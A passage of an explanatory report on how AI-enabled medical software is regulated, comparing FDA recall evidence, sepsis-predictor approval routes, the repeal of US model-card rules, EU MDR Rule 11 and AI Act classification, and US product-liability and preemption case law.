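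After adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance year and clinical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Recalls were even more strongly associated with the manufacturer being publicly traded (odds ratio 5.9). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls.

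Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products early. These companies may also have more customers, who notice more faults. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it can't show that missing validation causes recalls. It also relied on public validation reports, left out software updates not labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

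A second team found a weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, of which 43 had had a recall by August 2024. The raw figures look much like the earlier result:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
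| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The gap narrowed once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features of the devices. Devices missing this information had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. In their model, a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 3.7% chance of being recalled within a year if it had a study and a 4.9% chance if it did not, again with wide intervals.

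Hardware made a much clearer difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may partly explain why their estimate is higher.

On the other hand, Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model includes safety problems that users and makers reported after sale. If poor testing causes these problems, and the problems lead to recalls, adjusting for them hides part of the effect of poor testing. With only 43 recalled devices, there are too few to settle the matter. The two studies make a link between missing validation and recalls plausible, but its size is quite uncertain.

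Recalls are also an incomplete measure of safety, because someone has to notice a fault first. An overheating scanner is easy to notice, but a risk score that is too low for some patients may never be, since doctors will often attribute a bad outcome to the disease.

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require prospective evaluation, or issue clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Time-limited clearance would let useful products reach hospitals early, but the FDA would have to be willing to withdraw a product that many hospitals depended on.

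### Two ways to bring a sepsis predictor to hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours or days, so hospitals want software that predicts it. Two well-known American products reached hospitals by very different routes.

Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, built a sepsis model into its product, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review. Epic developed the model on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It calculated a new score every 15 minutes for patients throughout the hospital. Epic told customers that the model achieved an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

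In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Across 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals, the model had an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model for their hospital, as customers are supposed to do before using it.

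Epic later replaced this version. In October 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had changed the model's definition of sepsis to a more widely accepted one and made the model less dependent on whether doctors had already ordered antibiotics. The second change matters because an alert is of little use if it mainly detects that a doctor has started treatment. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't show how accurate the current product is.

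Prenosis took its Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route. Fierce Biotech's *Prenosis nabs de novo nod for AI-powered sepsis risk tool* explains that the software uses 22 biomarkers and other clinical data to place a patient in one of four risk levels for sepsis within 24 hours. It is for patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, and it does not send alerts.

FDA received the request in May 2023 and granted it in April 2024. By then Prenosis had trained the software on data from 2,366 patients and validated it on another 746, according to *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, Innolitics' summary of the FDA file. The target was an AUROC above 0.75. Three physicians judged which patients had sepsis, and the software's AUROC was 0.81 when a majority had to agree and 0.84 when all three had to agree. The lower bounds of the confidence intervals, 0.76 and 0.78, were also above the target.

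The decision letter from FDA (2024) created a class II type called "software device to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis". Other makers of sepsis software can now use Prenosis's product as a predicate. The new type does not automatically bring unreviewed sepsis models under review. FDA's current guidance treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, but the agency would still have to enforce that view against products already in hospitals.

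The two cases differ most obviously in timing. Prenosis had to produce a validation study for FDA to review before it could sell its product. Epic had tested its own model, but no regulator checked those tests, and hospitals had been using the model for years before Wong and colleagues published their evaluation. If FDA had required external validation at the start, doctors might have learned much earlier that the model performed poorly at some hospitals.

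An outside team obtained the 0.63 for Epic's model, whereas the 0.81 for ImmunoScore comes from the study that Prenosis submitted. Epic's own figures for its model were about the same as Prenosis's, and an independent test of ImmunoScore at a new hospital might also give a lower number. The difference between 0.63 and 0.81 therefore does not show that FDA review produces better software.

The patients also differed, since Epic's model had to pick out sepsis among everyone in the hospital, while Prenosis's software assesses people whose doctors are already worried. Neither set of figures shows whether patients lived longer. With only two products to compare, other differences between the companies could explain much of the contrast.

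### Federal transparency rules for predictive tools

Epic's model came under a different federal rule, known as HTI-1, in January 2025. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies electronic record software, finalised the rule in December 2023. It required developers of certified software to disclose information about the predictive tools they supplied with it. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes.

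Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the 31 "source attributes" that users could look up. They included who built and funded a tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer validated it and would monitor it. People often called the document containing these attributes a model card. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

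HTI-1 set no minimum level of accuracy, so a developer with a mediocre model could comply by disclosing its performance. The disclosure duty applied to tools that developers supplied as part of certified software, so a hospital that bought a separate product could not count on getting a model card (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). Still, HTI-1 covered many tools that FDA does not review.

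ONC's new rule, HTI-5, released on 26 October, repeals these requirements with effect from 28 December 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it kept its plan to abolish the model cards. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the repeal covers both the display of source attributes and the risk management duties.

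One reason ONC gave in the proposed rule, which Healthcare Dive quoted, was that it had no public evidence that the requirements had improved care, for example by leading hospitals to drop untested algorithms. The requirements had been in force for only about a year, so the lack of evidence isn't surprising. ONC also argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

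Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed the repeal. Some replied that the main readers of model cards were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not doctors at the bedside. This is a good answer to ONC's point about clinicians. A single reading by a safety committee, before the hospital switches the tool on, could be enough to stop a bad purchase.

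ONC's argument about FDA is weak for decision support that Congress has excluded from device law, because FDA has no general power to review it. Criterion 4 of that exclusion partly makes up for this by leading makers to disclose much of the same information to doctors, but no agency checks those disclosures before the product goes on sale.

The nondiscrimination rule applies to hospitals and other providers that receive federal money. They must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule does not require a tool to be accurate, so a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases in every group could comply with it. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that make deceptive claims about their products, though usually only after customers have bought them.

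Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and again whenever the developer updates the model. A large hospital group may well get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to have staff who can assess the answers.

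## How European law classifies medical software and AI

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, classifies devices by 22 general rules instead of a list of device types like FDA's. A manufacturer works out its product's class by applying these rules to the product's intended purpose. If more than one rule fits, the highest resulting class applies. Rule 11 is the main rule for most software.

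### Rule 11 step by step

A maker first has to establish whether its software is a device. Under the MDCG's software guidance, MDCG 2019-11, this depends on whether the software does more than store, transmit or look up data, whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and whether it has a medical purpose. One example added in the June 2025 revision, and reported on the legal blog network LexBlog, is software inside an electronic record system that analyses a patient's test results, history and symptoms, then recommends treatments or warns of drug interactions. This software is a device in the EU, even though a clinician makes the decision. In the United States, a similar function could be outside device law if it met the four criteria for clinical decision support.

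Once the software qualifies, Rule 11 works as follows:

1. Software is in class IIa if it provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment.
2. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
3. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
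4. All other software is in class I.

Decision support software meets the condition in step 1 almost by definition, so it starts in class IIa, even if the disease is mild or a doctor checks every output. The German law firm Gleiss Lutz writes that virtually no medical device software is in class I under the current wording. The revised guidance added one class I example, an app that assists people with a communication disability. But the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, struggled to find software that might avoid the higher classes. It called one of its own candidates, a program that reminds people to drink fluids, rather far-fetched.

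Read literally, step 2 would put a great deal of software in class III, because a wrong decision about almost any serious disease could kill someone. MDCG's guidance avoids this by interpreting the rule with the IMDRF grid:

| Patient's condition | Software informs | Software drives | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

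IMDRF's two lowest categories both become class IIa, so the table has no class I. Under the guidance, software that analyses brain images to guide treatment of an acute stroke is class III. An app that detects abnormal heartbeats to help a physician diagnose a patient is class IIb, and the program that ranks chemotherapy options is class IIa. Courts have also ruled on individual apps.

A few kinds of software come under other rules. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, lists the main ones. Contraception apps are in class IIb. Therapeutic software is in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the patient is managed. Software that controls hardware, such as a surgical robot, is in at least the same class as the hardware.

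### What changes between class I and class IIa

To sell a class I program, the company compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the product complies with the MDR, and attaches the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU. The program must still meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, which apply to every class.

The maker of a class I program must also carry out a clinical evaluation, a documented assessment of the evidence that the product works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For software, MDCG expects the evaluation to show that the program's output is really connected with the disease, that the program calculates this output correctly, and that the results are useful in the intended patients. But no outsider normally reads the evaluation before a class I product reaches patients.

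For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body audits the company's quality system and examines the technical documentation, then issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. It audits the company again at least once a year. In classes IIa and IIb, it examines the documentation for a sample of the company's devices, so a start-up with one product can expect that product to be checked. In class III, it examines the documentation for every device, and the maker generally has to run a clinical investigation, which is a study on human subjects.

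Certification takes time and money. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which began the current reform, acknowledges that bottlenecks arose because very few notified bodies had been designated when the MDR took effect in 2021. There are now 51. The Commission's own evaluation found that the MDR had improved safety and transparency, but at "high and often disproportionate compliance costs". Amand-Eeckhout (2026), in *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, also reports unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. About 90% of European medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, and a certificate is a much bigger expense for a company with one app than for a manufacturer of scanners.

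EU lawmakers have responded to these problems by extending the deadlines for products already on sale under the old rules. The deadlines now fall at the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the product's class. Some older software is therefore still sold without an MDR certificate, although an identical new product would need one.

### Versions A, B and C in the EU

Version A of the imaginary application turns a conversation into a written summary, which is more than storing or transmitting data. The summary is also about an individual patient, so Version A meets the first two conditions in MDCG's guidance. It is outside device law only because the company claims no medical purpose for it.

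Version B gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses, so it is in at least class IIa. Because some of the patients are critically ill, MDCG's table puts it in class IIa if it only informs the doctor and class IIb if it drives the next step. Class IIb is the cautious choice, for the same reasons that category III was on the IMDRF grid. A strict reader of Rule 11 could argue for class III, because a missed heart attack can be fatal. The company needs a notified body whichever of these classes applies, and showing doctors the basis for each suggestion would not help it the way it could in the United States.

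Version C, which tells patients whether to go to hospital, was in category III on the IMDRF grid, so it is in class IIb. If it also named the disease, it would probably be in class III.

### How the device class triggers the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess that device.

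An AI device in class IIa therefore becomes high-risk by this route, but one in class I does not. A company whose device moves from class I to class IIa has to deal with both a notified body and the AI Act's high-risk rules. High-risk status under the AI Act does not raise a product's device class.

In its guidance on how the two laws fit together, MDCG (2025) repeats the AI Act's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. This definition covers large language models but probably not a calculator that applies a fixed dosing formula.

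The maker of a high-risk device has to do the following, on top of complying with device law:

- manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety
- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended patients, and examine them for bias
- build the system so that it automatically records events in a log
- tell users how accurate the system is, what its limits are and how to interpret its output
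- design the system so that a person can oversee it, and can override or stop it
- achieve a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the product's life.

Hospitals must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months.

Some of the AI Act's requirements overlap with the MDR, which already requires risk management, technical documentation, a quality system and monitoring after sale. To limit duplication, the AI Act allows a company to keep a single technical file and have its notified body check compliance with both laws. The Act's rules on data, logging and human oversight, and its duties on hospitals, go further than the MDR. If a company breaks a mandatory safety rule, that can also help an injured patient's claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The makers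 of general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, whatever their customers build.

Versions B and C both use a large language model and need assessment by a notified body, so both are high-risk AI systems. Version C might be high-risk even without notified body assessment, because a separate list in the AI Act covers systems for emergency patient triage. Version A is not high-risk, but an advertisement promising better diagnoses could make it both a class IIa device and a high-risk AI system.

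### The proposed rewrite of Rule 11

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a broad revision of the MDR, including a new Rule 11. The new text makes class I the default for software with a medical use and a clinical benefit, then lists exceptions:

- Class III is for software intended for a disease or condition in a critical situation, with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
- Class IIb is for a serious situation, with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, and for software that drives clinical management in a critical situation.
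- Class IIa is for a non-serious situation, for software that drives clinical management in a serious situation, and for software that informs it in a critical or serious one.

COCIR points out that these exceptions may leave nothing in the default class, class I. Every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, each of those words appears in an exception, and the highest applicable class prevails.

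The Commission wanted to follow the IMDRF grid, so a more generous reading is that the opening words of each exception refer only to the grid's column for software that treats or diagnoses. Class I would then cover software that informs or drives the care of non-serious conditions. This reading seems more plausible, because the literal one makes the default pointless, along with the clause about driving care in a critical situation. It also fits the Commission's aim as Al-Faruque reports it. At a conference in February, Commission official Nada Alkhayat said the Commission wanted to avoid placing software in a higher class when it has little effect on patients. But the exceptions do not contain the words "treat" or "diagnose", so a company could not be sure that its notified body or a court would agree.

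Two products show how much classification depends on interpretation. One is an app that predicts migraine attacks so that users can take their medicine in time, and the other predicts sepsis from hospital records and alerts doctors. The table's last row uses COCIR's competing text, in which professional oversight lowers the class.

| Version of Rule 11 | Migraine app | Sepsis predictor |
|---|---|---|
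| Current rule with MDCG's guidance | IIa | IIb |
| Commission's text, read literally | IIa | III |
| Commission's text, read with the IMDRF grid | I | IIb |
| COCIR's text | I | IIa |

On the generous reading, the migraine app's maker would no longer need a notified body, and the app would no longer be a high-risk AI system through the device route. The sepsis company would gain nothing. Only two of the nine cells in MDCG's table would change, both in the non-serious row. Software that informs the care of a serious condition would stay in class IIa, although it falls in IMDRF's lowest category.

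In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025), the law firm Baker McKenzie concludes that the new rule leaves too much room for interpretation. It expects arguments about the terms "serious" and "critical", and doubts that MDCG would clear up the ambiguity.

Other parts of the proposal would make class IIa itself less demanding. Certificates would no longer expire after five years unless the notified body had a reason to limit them. The notified body would examine the documentation of only one representative device from each group of similar devices. It could also audit a company every two years instead of every year if there were no safety concerns. Companies could agree a predetermined change control plan with their notified body, much as they can with FDA. If national authorities disagreed about whether a product was a device or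 which class it belonged to, they would have a formal procedure for coordinating their views and could consult an expert panel.

The Commission estimates that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered the changes targeted simplifications with no viable alternatives. This justification is weak, at least for the software changes, because COCIR's text is an alternative.

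### What industry wants instead

MedTech Europe (2026), the main trade association for medical technology companies, supports the reform's overall direction and asks for targeted changes. It argues that open-ended certificates and simpler handling of product changes would reduce bureaucracy while maintaining patient safety.

COCIR is more critical of Rule 11 and wants to drop the distinction between informing and driving clinical management. It argues that companies can word a program's intended purpose to say that it "informs" clinical management, even if a competitor's functionally similar program "drives" it. This criticism is fair, because the distinction rests on wording. But COCIR goes too far in claiming that the distinction would decide whether software stays in class I. On the generous reading of the Commission's text, both kinds of software are in class I only for non-serious conditions.

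COCIR's proposed replacement would classify software by how serious the condition is and whether a health professional oversees the software. All software for non-serious conditions would be in class I. Software for serious or critical conditions would be in class IIa if a professional oversees it. Without that oversight, it would be in class IIb for serious conditions and class III for critical ones.

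This test is attractive because a notified body can check whether a doctor sees each result before anyone acts on it and can reject it. But COCIR also accepts a looser form of oversight, in which a doctor monitors the software's performance over time, for example on a dashboard that shows whether accuracy is drifting. Under that definition, an app that patients use to check themselves for a stroke could drop from class III to class IIa. The doctor might learn from the dashboard after some months that the app misses too many strokes, but that would be too late to help the patients whose strokes it had already missed. The stricter form has a weakness too, because automation bias can affect even a doctor who checks every result.

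COCIR would prefer to have no class III for independent software. It found only three class III software items in Eudamed, the EU's device database, and all three program implanted nerve stimulators. It also notes that hardware for diagnosing melanoma would only be in class IIb, which is a reasonable point about consistency. The count is weaker evidence, because registration was not yet compulsory when COCIR checked the database, and because companies have a strong incentive to word their claims to avoid class III.

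COCIR's other objection to class III is that clinical investigations suit diagnostic software poorly, and that a good retrospective study may be scientifically stronger. This may be true of a program that labels scans, but it is less convincing for an app that advises patients, because stored data cannot show whether patients understand or follow the advice.

### The AI Act and the device reform in 2026

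The Commission's December 2025 proposal would also move the MDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of EU product laws. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly under Section A, but almost none of the Act would apply directly to medical devices after the move. Instead, the Commission could add AI requirements to device law "where needed", taking the AI Act's requirements into account. Notified bodies that assess AI devices would still have to meet the Act's standards for expertise.

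Meanwhile, EU lawmakers were negotiating a separate bill, the AI omnibus, to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act. In March 2026, MEPs voted to delay and simplify the rules for medical devices (Underwood, 2026, *MEPs Vote To Delay And Simplify AI Act Rules For Medical Devices*). According to MedTech Europe, Parliament wanted to fold the AI requirements into product laws such as the MDR, while the Council, which represents the member states, wanted the AI Act and those laws to keep applying in parallel.

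The Council's position prevailed in the deal the two sides reached in May. The omnibus left medical devices in Section A but postponed their high-risk duties to 2 August 2028, one year after Article 6(1) was due to apply. (MedTech Europe counts two years, from the date when most of the Act began to apply.) The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component and introduced a possible mechanism for limiting some AI Act requirements where product law offers equivalent safeguards.

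At the February conference, Sebastian Fischer of the certification company TÜV SÜD had warned that the extra year might not help much. Member states were waiting for the omnibus before passing national laws, and in the worst case the wait could use up the whole delay.

The argument about Section B continued after the omnibus because the MDR revision can still make the move. MedTech Europe now treats that revision as its main chance to change how AI requirements apply to devices. In June, member states' ambassadors reviewed the proposal. Agence Europe's *Medical devices* reported that governments supported simpler rules but were waiting for adjustments.

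On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the revision. The position largely keeps the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The committee probably kept the move to Section B in some form, since the German association TÜV-Verband complained the same day about exemptions from the AI Act.

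The committee's position now goes to the full Parliament, which must then agree on a final text with the Council. Until they do, the current Rule 11 applies and devices stay in Section A. The Commission expected the two institutions to adopt the revision in the second quarter of 2027. Most of it, including the new Rule 11, would apply six months after it enters into force, but the move to Section B would take effect immediately. If lawmakers keep to that timetable and accept the move, devices will leave Section A about a year before the high-risk duties are due to begin, so makers of medical AI would never have to comply with those duties directly.

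TÜV-Verband warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It represents Germany's TÜV companies, several of which are notified bodies that sell certification to device makers and would lose business if software moved to class I. Members of COCIR and MedTech Europe would save money from the same change, so all three associations have a financial interest in the result.

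TÜV-Verband's warning about independent checks is most persuasive for software near the boundary between serious and non-serious conditions. A maker that decided its app was for a non-serious condition could declare it class I, and no notified body would review the app or that decision. For an app that only predicts migraines, the risk is small and a certificate may well cost more than it is worth.

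The warning about the AI Act is stronger because the MDR has no close equivalent to the Act's detailed rules on training data or its duties for hospitals, and the proposal gives the Commission no deadline for replacing them. A company could therefore sell a sepsis predictor trained mostly on younger patients without having to meet any AI-specific rule on representative data, although its notified body might still notice the problem in the clinical evaluation. The Commission defends the move by arguing that overlapping rules stifle innovation, and some of the overlap is real.

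## How the category affects who is liable for harm

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about chest pain and breathlessness. The doctor enters her symptoms and test results into Version B of the imaginary application, which lists possible diagnoses. The list leaves out pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), and the doctor doesn't think of it. The woman goes home, collapses, and survives with permanent brain damage.

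When AI software misses a patient's diagnosis, the patient can sue the doctor for malpractice, and usually the hospital too. She may also want to sue the software company. In the United States, the software's regulatory category can determine whether a court will hear the claim against the company. In the EU, the category will not block that claim, but it affects how hard the claim is to prove.

### When federal law protects the maker

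Most American injury claims rest on state law. Federal law can block these claims under a rule called preemption, which can end a lawsuit before a jury hears any evidence. Since 1976, a preemption clause in the device statute has barred states from imposing requirements related to a device's safety or effectiveness that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this clause to a device with premarket approval. A court first asks whether the federal government has set requirements for the particular device. If it has, the court asks whether the patient's claim would impose different or additional ones. A claim for damages counts as a state requirement because a jury that finds a design defective is in effect demanding a different design.

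Premarket approval meets the first step of the federal preemption test because FDA has reviewed the device's safety and approved its label. The Congressional Research Service report *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims that the Supreme Court's 8 to 1 decision can bar, including strict liability and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing or labelling.

The Court had reached a different result for 510(k) devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), where the federal rules reflected "entirely generic concerns about device regulation generally". The law firm Gibson Dunn (2008) explains that the *Riegel* court kept this distinction by treating 510(k) clearance as an exemption for devices equivalent to existing ones.

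If Version B had premarket approval, the injured woman could not argue that the company should have designed it better or added a warning, but she generally could if it had 510(k) clearance. Few AI devices have premarket approval, so most makers lack the strongest protection against such claims.

A device maker can owe large damages when federal law does not preempt patients' claims. Bard, which makes filters that catch blood clots, argued that federal law preempted the claims of patients injured by its filters. The trial court disagreed, and a jury awarded one patient $1.6 million in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages, according to FDLI's *In re Bard IVC Filters Product Liability Litigation* (2021). The appeals court upheld the result. FDA had set some controls for these filters, but they addressed risks common to many devices, such as infection.

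Even premarket approval does not block every claim. Many courts allow a "parallel" claim, in which the maker's conduct violated both a federal device requirement and a state-law duty. In May 2026, in *DiToto v. Nevro*, a federal judge in Maryland let several claims proceed against the maker of a premarket-approved device, including some about manufacturing defects and under-reported injuries. Reed Smith's *DiToto Is a Total Mess* criticizes the ruling, partly because the judge applied a presumption against preemption that the Supreme Court had abandoned for clauses of this kind. Reed Smith writes for lawyers who defend device makers, but it quotes the Supreme Court on that point.

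A month later the Supreme Court strengthened the makers' position in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a case about a weedkiller. By 7 to 2, it held that federal pesticide law blocked a claim that the label should have carried a cancer warning. The Court relied on *Riegel* and called the preemption clauses for pesticides and medical devices "nearly identical". It also rejected the argument that new evidence of danger can make state claims possible again after a regulator has approved a label.

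That last point could matter for AI, because a program's accuracy can fall after approval, for example when a hospital buys new scanners. A patient who argues that the maker of a premarket-approved program should have warned doctors about the decline will now find it harder to avoid preemption. *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (Reed Smith, 2026) goes further and proposes using the decision against many parallel claims. Whether the decision reaches that far is less certain, since the Court noted that *Riegel* had not considered such claims.

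### The dispute over De Novo devices

Neither precedent fully fits De Novo devices. FDA examines evidence about the device itself, as it does for premarket approval, but for those in class II the only specific federal requirements are the special controls for the device type. Four federal trial courts have considered whether those controls can preempt a patient's claims.

| Case | Court | Preemption? | Reason |
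|---|---|---|---|
| *Tuttle v. Dexcom* (2021) | Northern Georgia | Not at that stage | FDA had not yet codified the controls |
| *Desch v. Merz* (2023) | Eastern New York | Not at that stage | The controls were too generic |
| *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024) | Western Louisiana | Yes | The controls were specific to the device type |
| *Higginbottom v. Dexcom* (2024) | Southern California | Yes, for Dexcom | FDA wrote the controls when classifying this device |

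Three of the cases concern the same product, Dexcom's G6 glucose monitor. Katelyn Dickson, who has type 1 diabetes, alleged that the monitor failed to warn her of dangerously low blood sugar, causing her to crash her car at 65 miles per hour. In *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana closely examined the special controls, which set performance requirements for the monitor's clinical studies and require its label to report accuracy in five ranges of blood glucose. Dickson did not allege that Dexcom had violated any of these requirements, so the court held that her claims about the design and label would add to them.

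The court gave Dickson one more chance to show that Dexcom should have updated its warnings, but dismissed that claim too in its second *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc* ruling (2024). The regulation that lets makers strengthen a device's warnings on their own initiative covers only devices with premarket approval. Her evidence, based on reports of faults and injuries, also did not show a new or greater risk.

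In *Higginbottom v. Dexcom, Inc*, published by FindLaw, the court reached different conclusions about whether federal law preempted claims against two companies over the same accident. According to the complaint, a teenager's Dexcom G6 monitor gave falsely high readings, his insulin pump delivered too much insulin, and he lost consciousness while driving and died. The court held that the claims against Dexcom were preempted, but did not reach that conclusion for Tandem, which made the pump. On the facts alleged, the pump was a class II device, and Tandem had not argued that FDA had set specific requirements for it. The court still dismissed the claims against Tandem, mostly because they lacked detail, but allowed the family to rewrite them.

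None of these rulings binds other courts. Tauber (2024), who welcomed *Dickson* on a blog for defence lawyers, concedes that the overwhelming majority of lower courts have read *Lohr* as ruling out preemption for any device without premarket approval. Ringel and Kenneally (2023), in *A de novo Look at the FDA's de novo Classification Process*, expected courts to examine each device's controls in detail, and courts did so in the later cases.

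For AI, liability will depend largely on how precisely FDA writes the controls. A rule requiring a certain accuracy in a certain group of patients resembles the glucose monitor's rules, while one requiring only clinical testing and clear labelling is closer to the rule in *Desch*. If Version C, which tells patients whether to go to hospital, went through De Novo, its maker would therefore have a legal as well as a commercial reason to propose detailed controls.

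Courts could also extend the reasoning in *Dickson* to products with 510(k) clearance, because later products of the same type have to meet the same special controls. Tauber cites a 2019 decision in which a court in Utah applied preemption to a 510(k) device on this basis. If appeals courts agreed, manufacturers of many class II AI products could gain protection from lawsuits without providing the evidence that premarket approval requires. Patients would get little in return where a study on stored scans is enough to meet the controls.

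### Is software a product?

The preemption clause covers only devices, so Version B's maker can't use it if the software meets the four criteria for excluded decision support. Software under FDA enforcement discretion is still legally a device, but its maker would struggle to identify a specific federal requirement that the patient's claim contradicts. The same is true of most class I software, which has to meet only general controls.

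The injured woman could therefore sue the maker of a non-device Version B without facing device preemption. But she might have trouble bringing a product liability claim, because American courts have traditionally tended to treat software as a service rather than a product.

Whether the law treats an AI system as a product or a service affects what an injured patient must prove. Under strict product liability, she must show that a defect in the product injured her. Under negligence, she must also show that the company was careless. She could still sue for negligence if the system were a service, but proving that a company was careless in building a large language model could take years of argument over its internal documents.

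Recent cases about chatbots have begun to change the courts' approach. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character A.I. chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the app was software and so not subject to strict product liability. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that on 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that the court treated the app as a product because the mother's claims were based on alleged defects in its design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes this as an extension of earlier decisions about social media platforms.

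*Garcia* is an early ruling by one trial court, so it doesn't settle the question. OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service" in a group of consolidated cases against the company. The National Law Review expects the issue to reach the appeal courts by the end of the decade, and notes that accepting OpenAI's description would end the product claims. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* raises another possible defence, that the constitutional right to free speech protects what a chatbot writes. At that stage of the case, the judge in *Garcia* was "not prepared to hold" that the app's output was speech.

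It is unclear how far *Garcia* would apply to a missed diagnosis. Version B's maker could argue that an incomplete list is bad information rather than bad app design. The woman could reply that the company designed the app to accept a report of chest pain without asking about recent surgery or long flights, both of which make a clot more likely. Identifying a design choice like this one would make her case stronger than showing only that the model gave a wrong answer.

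If courts accept software as a product, staying outside device law could leave a maker worse off in some states. The *Higginbottom* court held that California bars strict liability claims for design defects in prescription medical devices. Unregulated decision support is not a prescription device, so a patient could try to bring such a claim against its maker. A company that avoids FDA review saves that cost but may lose two legal defences.

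### How responsibility shifts to the doctor

A doctor commits malpractice by injuring a patient through care that falls below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor in the same situation. The software's category does not set this standard. Preemption does not protect the doctor either, because a malpractice claim concerns the doctor's care and not the requirements for a device. When federal law blocks the claims against a maker, the doctor and hospital may be the only defendants left, and the patient may get no compensation if both acted reasonably.

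The facts of *Dickson* show how a doctor's decision can become important. Dexcom advised pregnant women in its user guide not to use the monitor because its readings might be inaccurate. Dickson was pregnant when her doctor advised her to switch to it. According to a federal database, the doctor received more than $145,000 from Dexcom between 2019 and 2022.

Another rule, the learned-intermediary doctrine, limits what makers have to tell patients. Under California's version, the maker of a prescription drug or of many medical devices has to warn the doctor, not the patient, on the reasoning that the doctor understands the risks and can explain them. In 2024, California's highest court made failure-to-warn claims somewhat easier to win. A patient no longer has to prove that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's decision to prescribe. It can be enough that the doctor would have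 passed the warning on and that a sensible patient would then have refused the treatment.

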